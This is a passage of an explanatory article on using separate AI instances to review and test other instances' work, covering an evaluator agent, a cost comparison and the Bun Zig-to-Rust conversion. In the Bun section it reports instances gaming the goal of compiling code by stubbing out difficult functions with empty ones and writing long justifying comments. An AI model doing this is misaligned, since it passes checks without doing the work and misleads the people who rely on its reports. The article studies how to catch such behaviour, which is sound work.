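With these changes, the evaluator found real problems. In a music program, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was little use for judging whether the music sounded good. It also missed some bugs in less accessible features.

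Anthropic compared the full system with a single agent by having each build a program for making retro games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the player's controls, while the full system's did. The full system cost more than 20 times as much and had a planner, which expanded the request into a far more detailed specification. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, or what the single agent could have done with 20 times its budget.

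The benefit also changed with the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant problems throughout the work. Opus 4.6 could build more of it reliably alone, so the evaluator was unnecessary for those parts, but it still helped with work just beyond the builder's ability. Anthropic's later advice not to use workers to check Opus 5's work fits this pattern, though a hard enough job may still justify a reviewer.

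### Two reviewers for every writer

The largest published example of instances reviewing each other's code is the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 Claude instances at a time translated more than 535,000 lines in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

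For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. Sumner says the reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. When checking the translation, they also compared each new file with the original and with a written conversion guide.

In one case, the new code used a library to close a communication channel but freed the channel's memory before the library had finished. The library would then have used that memory and freed it again, which can crash a program. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer noticed the timing problem and proposed a one-line fix.

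General suspicion from reviewers wasn't always enough. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, instances replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the behaviour stopped within hours. Like the evaluator's minimum grades, this rule left less to the reviewers' judgment.

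After review, the code also went through Bun's existing test suite, which had about 60,000 tests on Linux, containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were in TypeScript, a different language from both the old and new versions, so they could run on either without translation. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite passed on every platform, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. He also read much of the code himself and checked whether the reviewers were catching discrepancies.

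Even so, the conversion introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One involved a debugging check that also performed a necessary step. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but Rust removes such checks from the version users receive, so the step was skipped. A writer and a reviewer with the same training could easily both have assumed that the code behaved the same because it looked the same.

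In another, less subtle regression, the new code set a limit on stored filenames using a value of 64, which was marked as a placeholder in a comment next to it. The value lowered the maximum from 8.4 million filenames to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The reviewers and the tests missed the error despite the comment.

Sumner doesn't report how many errors the reviewers caught, missed or reported wrongly, so we can't separate their contribution from the tests' contribution. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. The result is still impressive, and 19 regressions seems low for a program of this size. But few projects start with a finished program that defines the right behaviour and a huge test suite to check it.

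### What the useful checks had in common

The evaluator, the Bun reviewers and the leads in Bochum all worked in separate context windows, yet the Bochum leads still left most wrong answers unchallenged. A separate context may reduce a model's tendency to overrate its own work, but it doesn't give the reviewer anything to check the work against.

Explicit criteria helped when a reviewer noticed a fault but might otherwise have excused it. Reviewers can also use them to see where to look, as with the 27 criteria for the level editor. They help less with factual errors, because a lead can require every year to be correct and still not know that 1913 is wrong.

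Running the work provides information that neither instance had. If a button doesn't record, the evaluator finds out by pressing it, whatever its training led it to expect. This is how a system could get below 14.3% in the worked example, since a test can fail even when every copy of the model would make the same mistake.

However, it matters who writes the tests. Most of Bun's tests existed before the conversion began, so the instances converting the code couldn't build their misunderstandings into them. Anthropic advises having the instance that writes a feature also write its tests. This saves context, but if the instance has misunderstood the feature, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. The written agreement between builder and evaluator reduces this risk only if the evaluator checks the agreement against the user's request.

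In web research, the nearest equivalent to running a program is opening the source. The Bochum leads couldn't do this, so they had to judge each answer from memory or send out another worker. A lead that could open the page its worker cited would use some of the window space it had saved, but it could check whether the page was about the right book. Stojanovska and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. It would work best if workers always cited a page and the lead opened it only when an answer was important or looked doubtful. The low challenge rates suggest that the lead shouldn't be the only one deciding which answers look doubtful.
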